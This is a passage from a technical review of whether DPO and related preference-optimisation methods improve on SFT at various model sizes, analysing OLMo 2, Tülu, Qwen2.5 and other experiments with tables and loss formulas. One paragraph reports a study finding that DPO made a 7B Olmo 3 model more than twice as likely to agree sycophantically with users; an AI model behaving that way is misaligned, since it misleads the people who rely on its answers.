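The experiments disagree more mildly about gains. RLHF added about the same number of Elo points at every size in Anthropic's experiment, but helped larger policies less in OpenAI's and Tsinghua's. Anthropic's comparison data came from its largest model, which should have favoured large policies. Its policies had skipped SFT, whereas those at OpenAI and Tsinghua had already learned from example answers, and OpenAI's larger policy had learned more from them than its smaller one.

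The starting point matters especially for small models. Ouyang and colleagues measured the alignment tax against the original GPT-3, so their figures combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. Their published SFT scores can't separate the two, because PPO started from different SFT checkpoints. In the table, only the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Hou and colleagues measured what the preference stage added to an SFT checkpoint. Hou and colleagues' smallest policy had nine billion parameters, so the only such evidence below seven billion comes from Gao and colleagues' two policies, which were scored by a simulated judge.

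## Does preference optimisation add anything to SFT below seven billion parameters?

DPO has produced gains in models with one billion parameters. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by Minaee and colleagues, states in a footnote that training beyond SFT mainly improves models with at least seven billion parameters, and that SFT is sufficient for smaller ones. The footnote rests on one experiment, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues reported in *KTO* (2024), and their finding was narrower than the footnote's claim. The model families that show gains at one billion parameters were published after *KTO*.

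### The experiment behind the claim

The paper is mainly about Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. The claim about size comes from a preliminary experiment with four older methods: DPO, SLiC, conditional SFT and a simplified PPO. Conditional SFT puts one marker before good answers and another before bad ones during training, then supplies the good marker when the model answers. The simplified PPO learns from a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one.

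Ethayarajh and colleagues applied each method to Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and to Meta's first Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. They trained the models on a combination of three public preference datasets. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to test prompts with the preferred answers in the data, many of them written by people.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" reports that preference optimisation gave models of up to seven billion parameters "virtually no gains over SFT alone". Only the 13-billion and 30-billion Llama models won at least half of their comparisons, and only after DPO or the simplified PPO. The differences between methods were statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above.

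The survey's footnote gives a different boundary from the experiment, in which the seven-billion-parameter Llama model was among those that did not gain. The Llama results suggest a change somewhere between 7 and 13 billion parameters, but the experiment included no Llama model between those sizes. The footnote also omits that Ethayarajh and colleagues expected larger gains if the base models were stronger, or if the SFT data were less similar to the preference data.

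The SFT data was very similar to the preference data because it was a subset of the chosen answers. The models therefore had little left to learn from the preference stage except how the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones. This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer who uses different datasets for SFT and DPO.

The experiment's settings may also have lowered the small models' results. It used the same learning rate at every size, although the paper suggests that smaller models may benefit from a lower one. The smallest models may have over-optimised, as Rafailov and colleagues' one-billion-parameter Pythia model later did. Comparing every model with the same hard-to-beat answers could have hidden gains in the weaker ones.

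### Gains and null results at seven billion parameters

The same paper contains evidence that the caveat matters. In a later experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues started from a Mistral model with seven billion parameters that had been through SFT on one set of conversations. They then trained it for one pass on UltraFeedback, a separate preference dataset with AI-generated ratings. They compared DPO with KTO, which starts from the same log-ratio $r$ as DPO but measures it against a baseline $z_0$, an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. With equal weights on good and bad answers, its loss is

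$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{for a good answer,} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{for a bad answer.} \end{cases}$$

If the model makes a good answer more likely through a crude change that affects everything it writes, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely falls. To reduce the loss much further, the model has to learn what distinguishes the good answers.

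| Test | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 |

With the same preference data, DPO changed little, but KTO added 14.5 points in school mathematics. A model of this size that gains nothing from DPO may therefore still gain from preference data. In a 2026 comparison of eight training methods, the ranking also reversed at seven billion parameters.

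DPO did better in an experiment on OpenAssistant, a chat dataset. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model beat the dataset's preferred answers 60% of the time after DPO and 65% after KTO. The Llama model of the same size in the first experiment had not reached 50% with any method. The two experiments used different test prompts, but the newer base model probably accounts for part of the difference.

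In *Insights into Alignment* (2024), none of the four methods tested on a Mistral model (DPO, KTO, IPO and CPO, another relative of DPO) beat SFT on MMLU. Applied after SFT, they scored between 59.1 and 59.9. KTO had the best score of the four on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. MMLU measures factual knowledge, and preference optimisation teaches very little of that, so MMLU scores should stay flat at any model size.

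### GPT-2 and OPT-350M

Evidence from below one billion parameters is much weaker. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. The main task was to decide whether two Quora questions meant the same thing, with 283,011 training examples. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label was the rejected one.

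SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy and DPO alone reached 89.46%. Three passes of SFT followed by DPO gave 89.77%, and nine passes followed by DPO gave 90.05%. Adding DPO to the best SFT checkpoint therefore increased the number of correct answers by about 73 out of 40,430.

Feng and Yang ran each setting once, picked the best checkpoint using the same 40,430 questions, and make no claim of statistical significance. Their search for DPO settings shows that the difference means little. The best run in that search started from the same SFT checkpoint and scored 89.75%, slightly less than the checkpoint. The final run used the same learning rate and beta but scored 0.3 points more.

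There is a deeper problem with the task. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big).$$

When there are only two possible labels, the network gives each a score, and the probability of the correct one is $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's. The wrong label has the remaining probability, $1 - \sigma(z)$, and

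$$\log \sigma(z) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(z)\big) = z.$$

This version of DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta z)$, while SFT minimises $-\log \sigma(z)$. The only difference is the constant beta, which was 0.2. If the code matches the printed formula, the experiment compared SFT with a rescaled version of itself, so we would expect the two to perform almost equally, as they did. Feng and Yang attribute the result to the two training signals being very similar.

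In open-ended writing, the two losses differ because lowering the probability of one rejected answer does not automatically raise that of the chosen one. Feng and Yang's second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, is closer to open-ended writing, but it had at most 325 preference pairs, made from 65 poems.

More training data and full fine-tuning each raised accuracy more than DPO did in the Quora experiments. Ten times as much training data raised SFT accuracy from 83.9% to 88.7%. Training all the weights instead of a rank-8 LoRA adapter raised it from 87.70% to 89.87%. DPO added 0.78 points to the LoRA model's accuracy, more than it added to the fully fine-tuned model's, but the LoRA model had more errors left to correct.

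In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained OPT-350M, Meta's 350-million-parameter model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A separate reward model scored answers to 50 potentially harmful prompts and 50 ordinary ones. Pant inspected examples before choosing which scores counted as harmless or helpful.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Mean |
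|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

The comparison is unfair to DPO, which looks much worse than SFT here. SFT ran for two passes through the data, whereas DPO ran for one and trained only a LoRA adapter because GPU memory was limited. Low-rank training can handicap smaller models. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, lowered average scores in SFT experiments with Llama 2 by about 10% for the smallest model and 3% for the largest. That smallest model had seven billion parameters, twenty times as many as Pant's.

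Comparing SFT with SFT followed by DPO is fairer, since both models went through the same SFT stage. Adding DPO raised helpful answers from 28 to 33 out of 50 and lowered harmless ones from 24 to 22. With 50 prompts, the standard error of each percentage is about seven points, so neither change is reliable. The answers were also limited to 50 tokens, which is too short for many useful replies. In the table, SFT alone did better on harmlessness, although Pant describes the combined model as the best on every measure.

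### DPO gains in three open model families

Model families with published scores for every stage of training provide better evidence. Three come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, all trained with SFT and then DPO. For the preference data, the team collected answers from 20 models of various sizes and from its own SFT models, and GPT-4o rated them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team used the top-rated answer as the chosen response and a random one of the rest as the rejected response.

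The OLMo 2 recipes were similar but not identical across sizes. The 7B and 13B models shared one SFT dataset, and the 1B and 32B models shared a slightly smaller, cleaner one. The 7B and 13B models each had their own preference dataset of about 370,000 prompts. The team tuned the DPO learning rate separately for the 7B, 13B and 32B models, so one of the doubts about the Pythia and Llama experiment does not apply here.

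Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2, a family of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used UltraFeedback and the same DPO settings for all three sizes. These settings came from an earlier seven-billion-parameter model, so they may suit the smallest Tülu 2 model best. *Tülu 3* (2024), by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, introduced the third family, which includes a 405-billion-parameter model as a reference point far above the other sizes.

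The table shows each model's average test score before and after DPO. The last two columns give its win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat test, and the change in that win rate converted to Elo points.

| Model | Average before DPO | Average after DPO | Points gained | Share of headroom closed | Chat win rate | Approximate Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 36.9 | 40.6 | +3.7 | 6% | 2.4% to 9.5% | 250 |
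| OLMo 2 7B | 51.4 | 55.9 | +4.5 | 9% | 10.2% to 27.9% | 210 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 56.6 | 62.0 | +5.4 | 12% | 11.5% to 38.3% | 270 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61.7 | 68.8 | +7.1 | 19% | 16.9% to 44.1% | 240 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 54.7 | 56.3 | +1.6 | 4% | 73.9% to 85.1% | 120 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 61.5 | 61.6 | +0.1 | 0% | 78.9% to 89.5% | 140 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 73.8 | 72.1 | −1.7 | −6% | 86.6% to 95.1% | 190 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | +2.1 | 9% | 30.4% to 49.8% | 140 |

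Scores are comparable only within a family. The Tülu 2 team used the first version of AlpacaEval, which compares models against a weaker opponent. The other two teams used the second version and adjusted the win rates for answer length, so the Elo conversions are rough.

The smallest OLMo 2 model gained 3.7 points on average, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that SFT is sufficient below seven billion parameters. Larger OLMo 2 models gained more points even though they had less room to improve. Differences in SFT data do not explain this trend, because it also appears between models trained on the same SFT data (7B and 13B, and 1B and 32B).

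Much of the trend comes from AlpacaEval, one of the ten tests in the average. Without it, the mean gains at the four sizes are 3.3, 3.0, 3.0 and 4.8 points, so there is no increase between 1 and 13 billion parameters. The increase on AlpacaEval also depends on the unit of measurement. The 1B model gained 7 percentage points and the 32B model gained 27, but both gains equal about 240 to 250 Elo points. Anthropic's RLHF experiments also found roughly equal Elo gains across sizes.

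The effect of size varied a great deal between tests, as the changes after DPO in OLMo 2 show.

| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | +16.6 | +6.1 | +11.6 | +11.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | +7.1 | +17.7 | +26.8 | +27.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +6.9 | +8.0 | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +4.3 | +7.4 | +6.8 | +12.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | +3.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
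| MATH (competition mathematics) | +0.9 | +5.0 | +5.7 | +10.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | +0.2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| PopQA (rare facts) | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| Safety | −3.3 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −1.9 |

The 1B model improved most at following instructions, such as those requiring a certain format or length, and it gained more there than any larger model. It improved about as much as the others at school mathematics but hardly improved on competition problems. A plausible explanation is that DPO makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, and a 1B model can solve few competition problems to begin with. Safety scores fell at every model size.

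These gains are probably a little overstated, because the development team was trying to raise these scores and tried up to four random seeds for the final settings of the 7B and 13B models. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to imitate stronger models, since other models wrote many of the chosen answers.

### Why Tülu 2 shows the opposite trend

In the Tülu 2 family, the average gain shrinks with size and turns into a loss at 70 billion parameters. Most of the decline comes from TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages. DPO lowered that score by 1.9 points at 7B, 13.5 at 13B and 17.8 at 70B. Without TydiQA, the average gains on the remaining six tests are 3.1, 2.4 and 1.0 points. (The published average for the 7B model after DPO also seems too low: the seven scores behind it average 57.1, not 56.3.)

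On AlpacaEval, the gain from DPO shrinks with model size in percentage points but grows in Elo points. DPO added 11.2 percentage points to the win rate at 7B, 10.6 at 13B and 8.5 at 70B. The 70B model was already winning 86.6% of its comparisons before DPO, which removed 63% of its losses, compared with 43% for the 7B model. In Elo points, the gain rises from about 120 at 7B to 190 at 70B. Longer answers may account for some of the gain, since the 7B model's answers became about 15% longer after DPO and this version of the test did not correct for length.

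One Tülu 2 result fits the idea of a threshold. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the 7B model scored 6.30 before DPO and 6.27 after it, while Ivison and colleagues report large improvements at 13B and 70B. However, the 7B model improved on AlpacaEval, so whether DPO appears to have worked at that size depends on which chat test is used.

The 405B Tülu 3 model also suggests that gains don't keep growing with size. Its average rose by 2.1 points, less than the 1B OLMo 2 model's, and its MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9. Lambert and colleagues used a different base model and different tests, and a model that starts with an average of 77.5 has less room to improve.

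### Whether more SFT would do the same job

A gain after DPO could come simply from extra training on good answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) checked this directly using part of its preference data, in which Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. More SFT on the chosen answers lowered the model's scores on every test, but DPO on the same pairs produced strong gains in mathematics and programming.

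The chosen answers were evidently not good enough to copy, at least for a model that had already been through extensive SFT, but the model could still learn from how they differed from a much weaker model's answers. In the Pythia and Llama experiment, by contrast, the models had already learned most of what they could from the preference data through SFT.

The advantage at seven billion parameters also lasted through the next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. After 1,000 steps of RLVR, the model that had been through DPO generally did better than the one that had gone straight from SFT to RLVR, though the gap nearly closed on a few difficult tests, such as the AIME mathematics competition.

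Preference optimisation can improve a model's average score while making a specific behaviour worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, after DPO, the 7B Olmo 3 model became more than twice as likely to show sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with what a user says. RLVR did not remove the problem. Training only on pairs from the large and small Qwen3 models produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

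### Repairing a fault in CantoneseLLM

How much a preference stage adds also depends on the faults SFT leaves behind. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese. One has 8 billion parameters, and the other, 30B-A3B, has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Both write their reasoning in a marked block before they answer.

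SFT damaged this ability. There was too little long reasoning written in Cantonese, so many training examples contained only short reasoning. For the 8B model, the team also removed the reasoning from a quarter of the examples to preserve the model's ability to answer directly. After SFT, the 8B model left the reasoning block empty in 64.5% of its answers, compared with 13.2% for the larger model.

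For the DPO stage, each model wrote four answers to each of 60,850 prompts. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the answers, and the scoring favoured complete reasoning in Cantonese. The team used the scores to build 12,204 preference pairs for the 8B model and 14,679 for the larger one. The table gives average scores on multiple-choice tests about Hong Kong and general knowledge.

| Stage | 8B | 30B-A3B |
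|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 69.51 | 74.36 |
| After SFT | 48.99 | 61.90 |
| After DPO | 59.18 | 64.17 |
| After RLVR | 62.80 | 73.16 |

DPO recovered half of what the 8B model had lost and raised its scores in all five categories. The larger model gained 2.3 points, almost entirely from a 15.9-point rise on MMLU, while its other four categories changed by between −2.3 and +0.5 points. The larger model also had a different main fault, which was that it often repeated itself until it reached the length limit. DPO reduced the share of answers that hit the limit from 24.9% to 12.5%.

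This is weak evidence that smaller models benefit more from DPO, because the two models had different faults and the DPO data targeted the 8B model's fault, missing reasoning. In the RLVR stage the order reversed, and the larger model gained 9.0 points while the smaller gained 3.6. Cheng and colleagues also trained each size only once.

The scores after DPO are probably too low. The team had required the chosen answer in each preference pair to be longer than the rejected one, and DPO taught the models to write more even when the test asked for a single letter. The share of answers that were just a letter fell from 70% after SFT to 10% after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score dropped from 89.3 to 77.4, and 29 of its 84 answers did not begin with a letter, which the scoring program required.

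### Whether a threshold at seven billion parameters survives

Preference optimisation can improve on SFT below seven billion parameters. The 1B OLMo 2 model improved on eight of ten tests after DPO, and Mahadik and colleagues' 4B Qwen3 model clearly beat its SFT checkpoint. Some models with seven billion parameters or more gained little or nothing on particular tests. Together, these results contradict a general threshold at seven billion parameters.

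Ethayarajh and colleagues' finding may well be correct for the models and data they used. The first Llama models were trained on 1 to 1.4 trillion tokens, whereas the 7B OLMo 2 model was trained on about 4 trillion before its final stage of pretraining. The OLMo 2 preference data also came from a different source than the SFT answers, and GPT-4o labelled it. Any of these differences could have made DPO more useful to small models. No experiment here varies them one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

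Size still seems to affect which abilities improve. A developer who wants a 1B model to follow instructions more closely has good reason to try DPO, but the OLMo 2 results suggest it is unlikely to improve competition mathematics much. Neither the GPT-2 study nor the OPT-350M study can settle whether DPO helps below one billion parameters. A convincing test would need open-ended answers, a proper reference model, several random seeds and an SFT-only model given the same amount of extra training.

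## Eight training methods compared from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

A developer with a small model may have time for SFT or preference optimisation but not both. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares SFT with DPO, a preference optimisation method, as alternatives on school mathematics. The two tied at 0.5 billion parameters, SFT did better at 1.5 and 3 billion, and DPO did clearly better at 7 billion. Li concludes that scale caused the reversal, but the runs differed in more than model size.

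### Data, training and scoring

Li used four Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Li started both SFT and DPO from these checkpoints, so the results show which method works better alone, whereas the OLMo 2 and Tülu results show what DPO adds after SFT.

The problems came from GSM8K, which has 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Li used the dataset's worked solutions for SFT and pairs of model-generated answers for the preference methods. Every method at every size used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and made three passes through its data. The listed settings imply only 150 weight updates per run. Li trained all the weights of the three smaller models but only a rank-16 LoRA adapter at 7 billion parameters, because the available hardware couldn't handle full fine-tuning at that size.

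The study covers SFT, four preference methods that learn from fixed data (DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO), and three online reinforcement learning methods (SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO), in which the model writes new answers throughout training. The online methods are all versions of GRPO. The model writes four answers to each problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training favours the answers that did better than the rest of their group. The three methods limit the size of each update differently. According to the documentation for oxRL, Li's training software, SGRPO applies the limit to each token and GSPO to the whole answer. CISPO uses the limited value as a fixed weight on each token.

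Under the main score, an answer counts only if the right number appears in the required format. The 0.5B model received only the question, while the 1.5B and 7B models also received eight solved examples.

Li planned to repeat the runs with different random seeds, but a bug in the data shuffling made most of the repeats identical. After fixing it, Li retrained the five offline methods at 1.5B with three seeds each, and some of the 3B models with one or two. The 7B results, and nearly all the offline ones at 0.5B, are in effect single runs. This matters because some scores changed considerably in the reruns. At 1.5B, DPO fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO from 43.4% to 38.7%.

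### The IPO and SimPO losses

IPO keeps DPO's two log-ratios but gives the gap between them a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With beta at 0.1, the value Li used, the target gap is 5. A pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 has exactly that gap, so IPO would not change it, whereas DPO would keep widening it. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* why IPO sets a target. DPO has no separate reward model to restrain the policy, which can end up giving a single answer with near certainty.

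IPO's target gap is relative to the reference model, so a gap of 5 may not correct the ranking if the reference model gives the wrong answer a much higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives this weakness from IPO's formula.

SimPO drops the reference model altogether. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that DPO's reward is a poor match for how a model writes, since the reference model plays no part in generating answers. They use the average log-probability per token instead:

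$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. The score is divided by length because a long answer has a lower total log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality. SimPO needs less memory because it has no reference model, which helps on small hardware. But it also has no explicit term to keep the policy near its starting point, so Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data for that.

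### Results by size

The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved under strict scoring.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
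| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

SimPO was the worst offline method at the three smaller sizes, and at 3B it made the model worse. At 7B, SimPO ranked first and SFT ranked last.

How DPO's own gain changes with model size depends on the measure, as in the OLMo 2 and Tülu families. The next table gives the gain in points and the share of headroom closed.

| Parameters | DPO minus SFT | Points gained with DPO | Headroom closed, DPO | Headroom closed, SFT | Headroom closed, SimPO |
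|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.0 | 14.4 | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| 1.5B | −5.3 | 17.9 | 26% | 34% | 11% |
| 3B | −3.9 | 3.8 | 4% | 9% | −4% |
| 7B | +7.4 | 8.0 | 33% | 2% | 41% |

DPO raised the 7B model's score by about half as many points as it raised the scores of the two smallest models. But the 7B model gained the most as a share of its headroom, meaning the points it had left to gain. The 3B model doesn't fit either trend.

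Online reinforcement learning gave the best result at 1.5B, where SGRPO beat SFT by 3.6 points, but it did slightly worse than SFT at 0.5B. Li attributes this to the 1.5B model solving enough problems to learn from its own successes. A rough calculation supports this explanation. When the four answers in a group are all right or all wrong, there is no difference to learn from. If every problem were equally hard and each model's chance of solving one equalled its starting test score, this would happen in 42% of groups at 0.5B and 23% at 1.5B.

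At 1.5B, however, SGRPO took 84 minutes on two GPUs, while SFT took 14 minutes on one. CISPO failed completely at both sizes. Li did not run any of the online methods at 3B or 7B, so it is unknown whether SGRPO would have kept its lead.

### Whether scale caused the reversal

The 3B scores mostly reflect formatting. When Li rescored the answers with a flexible rule, which looks for the number anywhere in the output, the starting 3B model's score rose from 10.7% to 62.9%. The table gives the flexible scores. Those for 1.5B and 3B come from the runs before the bug fix.

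| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 62.9 | – |
| SFT | 55.6 | 44.3 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 42.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.3 | – | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | – | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.1 | 40.6 | 81.0 |

At 3B, every method made the model about 20 points worse at reaching the right number. SFT and DPO scored higher than the starting model under the strict rule only because more of their answers had the required format. DPO's small gain of 3.8 points at this size is therefore not evidence that DPO helps a 3B model less.

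Under the flexible scoring rule, SFT still leads DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5B, and DPO still leads by 4.7 at 7B, which is about three standard errors on a test of this length. SimPO rises to first place at 7B under the strict rule but comes fourth of five under the flexible one. Its lead over DPO under the strict rule was only 2 points in a single run.

At 7B, SimPO scored 4.9 points higher under the strict rule than under the flexible one, which Li takes as a sign of exceptionally good formatting. The gap could also arise if the model kept writing after giving its answer, because flexible scoring usually takes the last number in the output.

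LoRA is another possible cause, since only the 7B models used it. To test this, Li retrained the 3B model with LoRA and compared the strict scores.

| Method | 3B, all weights | 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| DPO | 14.4 | 16.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 6.9 |

LoRA made no detectable difference, given that the two DPO runs that trained all the weights differed from each other by 4 points. Li argues that LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the reversal at 7B. The argument is reasonable but weak, because formatting failures dominated all of these scores and could have hidden an effect. The original SFT run that trained all the weights also scored exactly the same as the LoRA run, 18.04%, and the two SimPO scores match to the second decimal place. Separately trained models rarely solve exactly the same number of problems, which raises some doubt about whether the two sets of runs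 were really trained differently. Training all the weights of the 7B model would be the decisive test, but no such run is reported.

Li also attributes the gap between DPO's scores at 3B (16.0%) and 7B (83.9%) to scale. The models' scores already differed by 65 points before training, which accounts for almost all of the gap, and much of that difference also comes from formatting.

At 0.5B, the choice of prompt makes Li's gains hard to interpret. Li's starting model solved 19.6% of the problems, but nano-verl's *Algorithm Baselines* (2025), a results page for a training library, lists 36.4% for the same model before training and 56.7% after PPO. The difference between the two starting scores is larger than any gain Li found at this size. A method's gain at 0.5B could therefore come largely from teaching the model a format that a different prompt would have produced without training. Li's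 7B scores also look low. verl, a similar library, lists 92% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SPIN, a relative of DPO that uses the model's own earlier answers as the rejected ones.

Li used one learning rate for every model size, although the best rate for DPO changes with size. Li also used the same rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. SFT's gain of 0.6 points at 7B may partly reflect a learning rate that was too low.

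The recorded training time was about 12 minutes for a 3B run, with or without LoRA, and about five and a half hours for a 7B run. The 7B model has little more than twice as many parameters, so with the same number of updates it should not take 27 times as long. Something else about the 7B runs was probably different.

Li trained SimPO with a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, far from the beta of 2.0 to 2.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend. With Li's settings, the chosen answer reaches the margin only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected answer's, which makes its tokens about 150 times as probable. Two answers from the same model hardly ever differ that much. The gradient weight therefore stays near $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$ for almost every pair, so training gives pairs the model has already learned about as much weight as the rest. With a beta of 2 and a margin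 of 1, a difference of 0.5 per token would be enough. This could explain SimPO's poor results in the small models, but not why the same settings did well at 7B.

The training data also differed between methods. SFT used GSM8K's written solutions, while DPO used answers that a model had generated. A model that already solves three quarters of the problems may gain little from copying someone else's short solutions, and may even lose some of its own way of reasoning. A 1.5B model that solves only a third has more to learn from a correct solution. If so, the reversal depends on ability, which rises with size, but it is due to the difference in data as much as the difference in losses. Li could have separated the two effects by running SFT on the chosen answers from the preference pairs.

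A study with better tuning supports the 7B result. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, searched for the best learning rate and beta for each of eight preference methods. Their experiments took about 651 GPU-days, against about 10 for Li's. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on a larger collection of maths problems, first with SFT and then with each preference method. The table gives the models' GSM8K scores.

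| Method | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| SFT, then IPO | 82.4 | 86.6 |
| SFT, then SimPO | 78.9 | 85.9 |

DPO added about 16 points at both sizes, which was 49% of the headroom at 7B and 55% at 14B. SimPO scored lower than DPO even after tuning, and its best beta was 20, which is 200 times the value Li used. Preference methods therefore do seem to beat SFT at 7B, at least when they are applied after SFT, but SimPO's advantage over DPO does not look real. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained no models smaller than 7B on mathematics, so their results cannot confirm that SFT wins at 1.5B.

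SFT's win at 1.5B is well supported within Li's experiment, which used three seeds and found a gap several times larger than the variation between them. A developer with correct worked solutions and a model of that size has good reason to start with SFT, which is also cheaper. It is much less certain that adding parameters alone would reverse the result.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss, but none of the 19 variants Li tested on the 1.5B model was significantly better than plain DPO. Li trained the model on GSM8K with plain DPO and each variant, using five seeds per method. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, and SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2%.

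The two best versions were ORPO, at 53.9%, and DPOP, at 53.6%. Both are hybrid losses that help keep the chosen answer's probability up. Their leads of about 4 points would be significant in a single comparison, but Li made 19, which makes a lucky winner likely, and so divided the usual 5% threshold by 19. Scores varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points for plain DPO. Another version that varied as much would have to win by about 6 points to pass the test. The experiment therefore rules out very large improvements, but it could easily have missed a real gain of 3 or 4 points.

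The results also call for caution because Li reports using each method's published default settings instead of tuning them, but SimPO's beta was not the published value. In addition, 12 of the 20 versions ended with exactly the same training loss on all five seeds, apparently because of the shuffling bug. Those identical losses are hard to reconcile with the differences in the versions' test scores.

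Li estimates that choosing a better loss adds about one point, while using a larger model adds about 50. This comparison is broadly fair, since the worst 7B model solved far more problems than the best 1.5B one. But one point is too low at 7B, where the four preference methods differed by up to 5.6 points under strict scoring and up to 4 under flexible scoring.

The choice of loss may matter more at some model sizes than others. Gorbatovski and colleagues divide the methods into pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, and pointwise losses, which push each answer's score up or down separately. DPO, IPO and SimPO are pairwise. On chat tests, the two groups did about equally well with a 3B Llama model, but the pairwise methods did better on every measure with an 8B Llama model. On mathematics, the groups were level at 7B and the pairwise methods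 did better at 14B.

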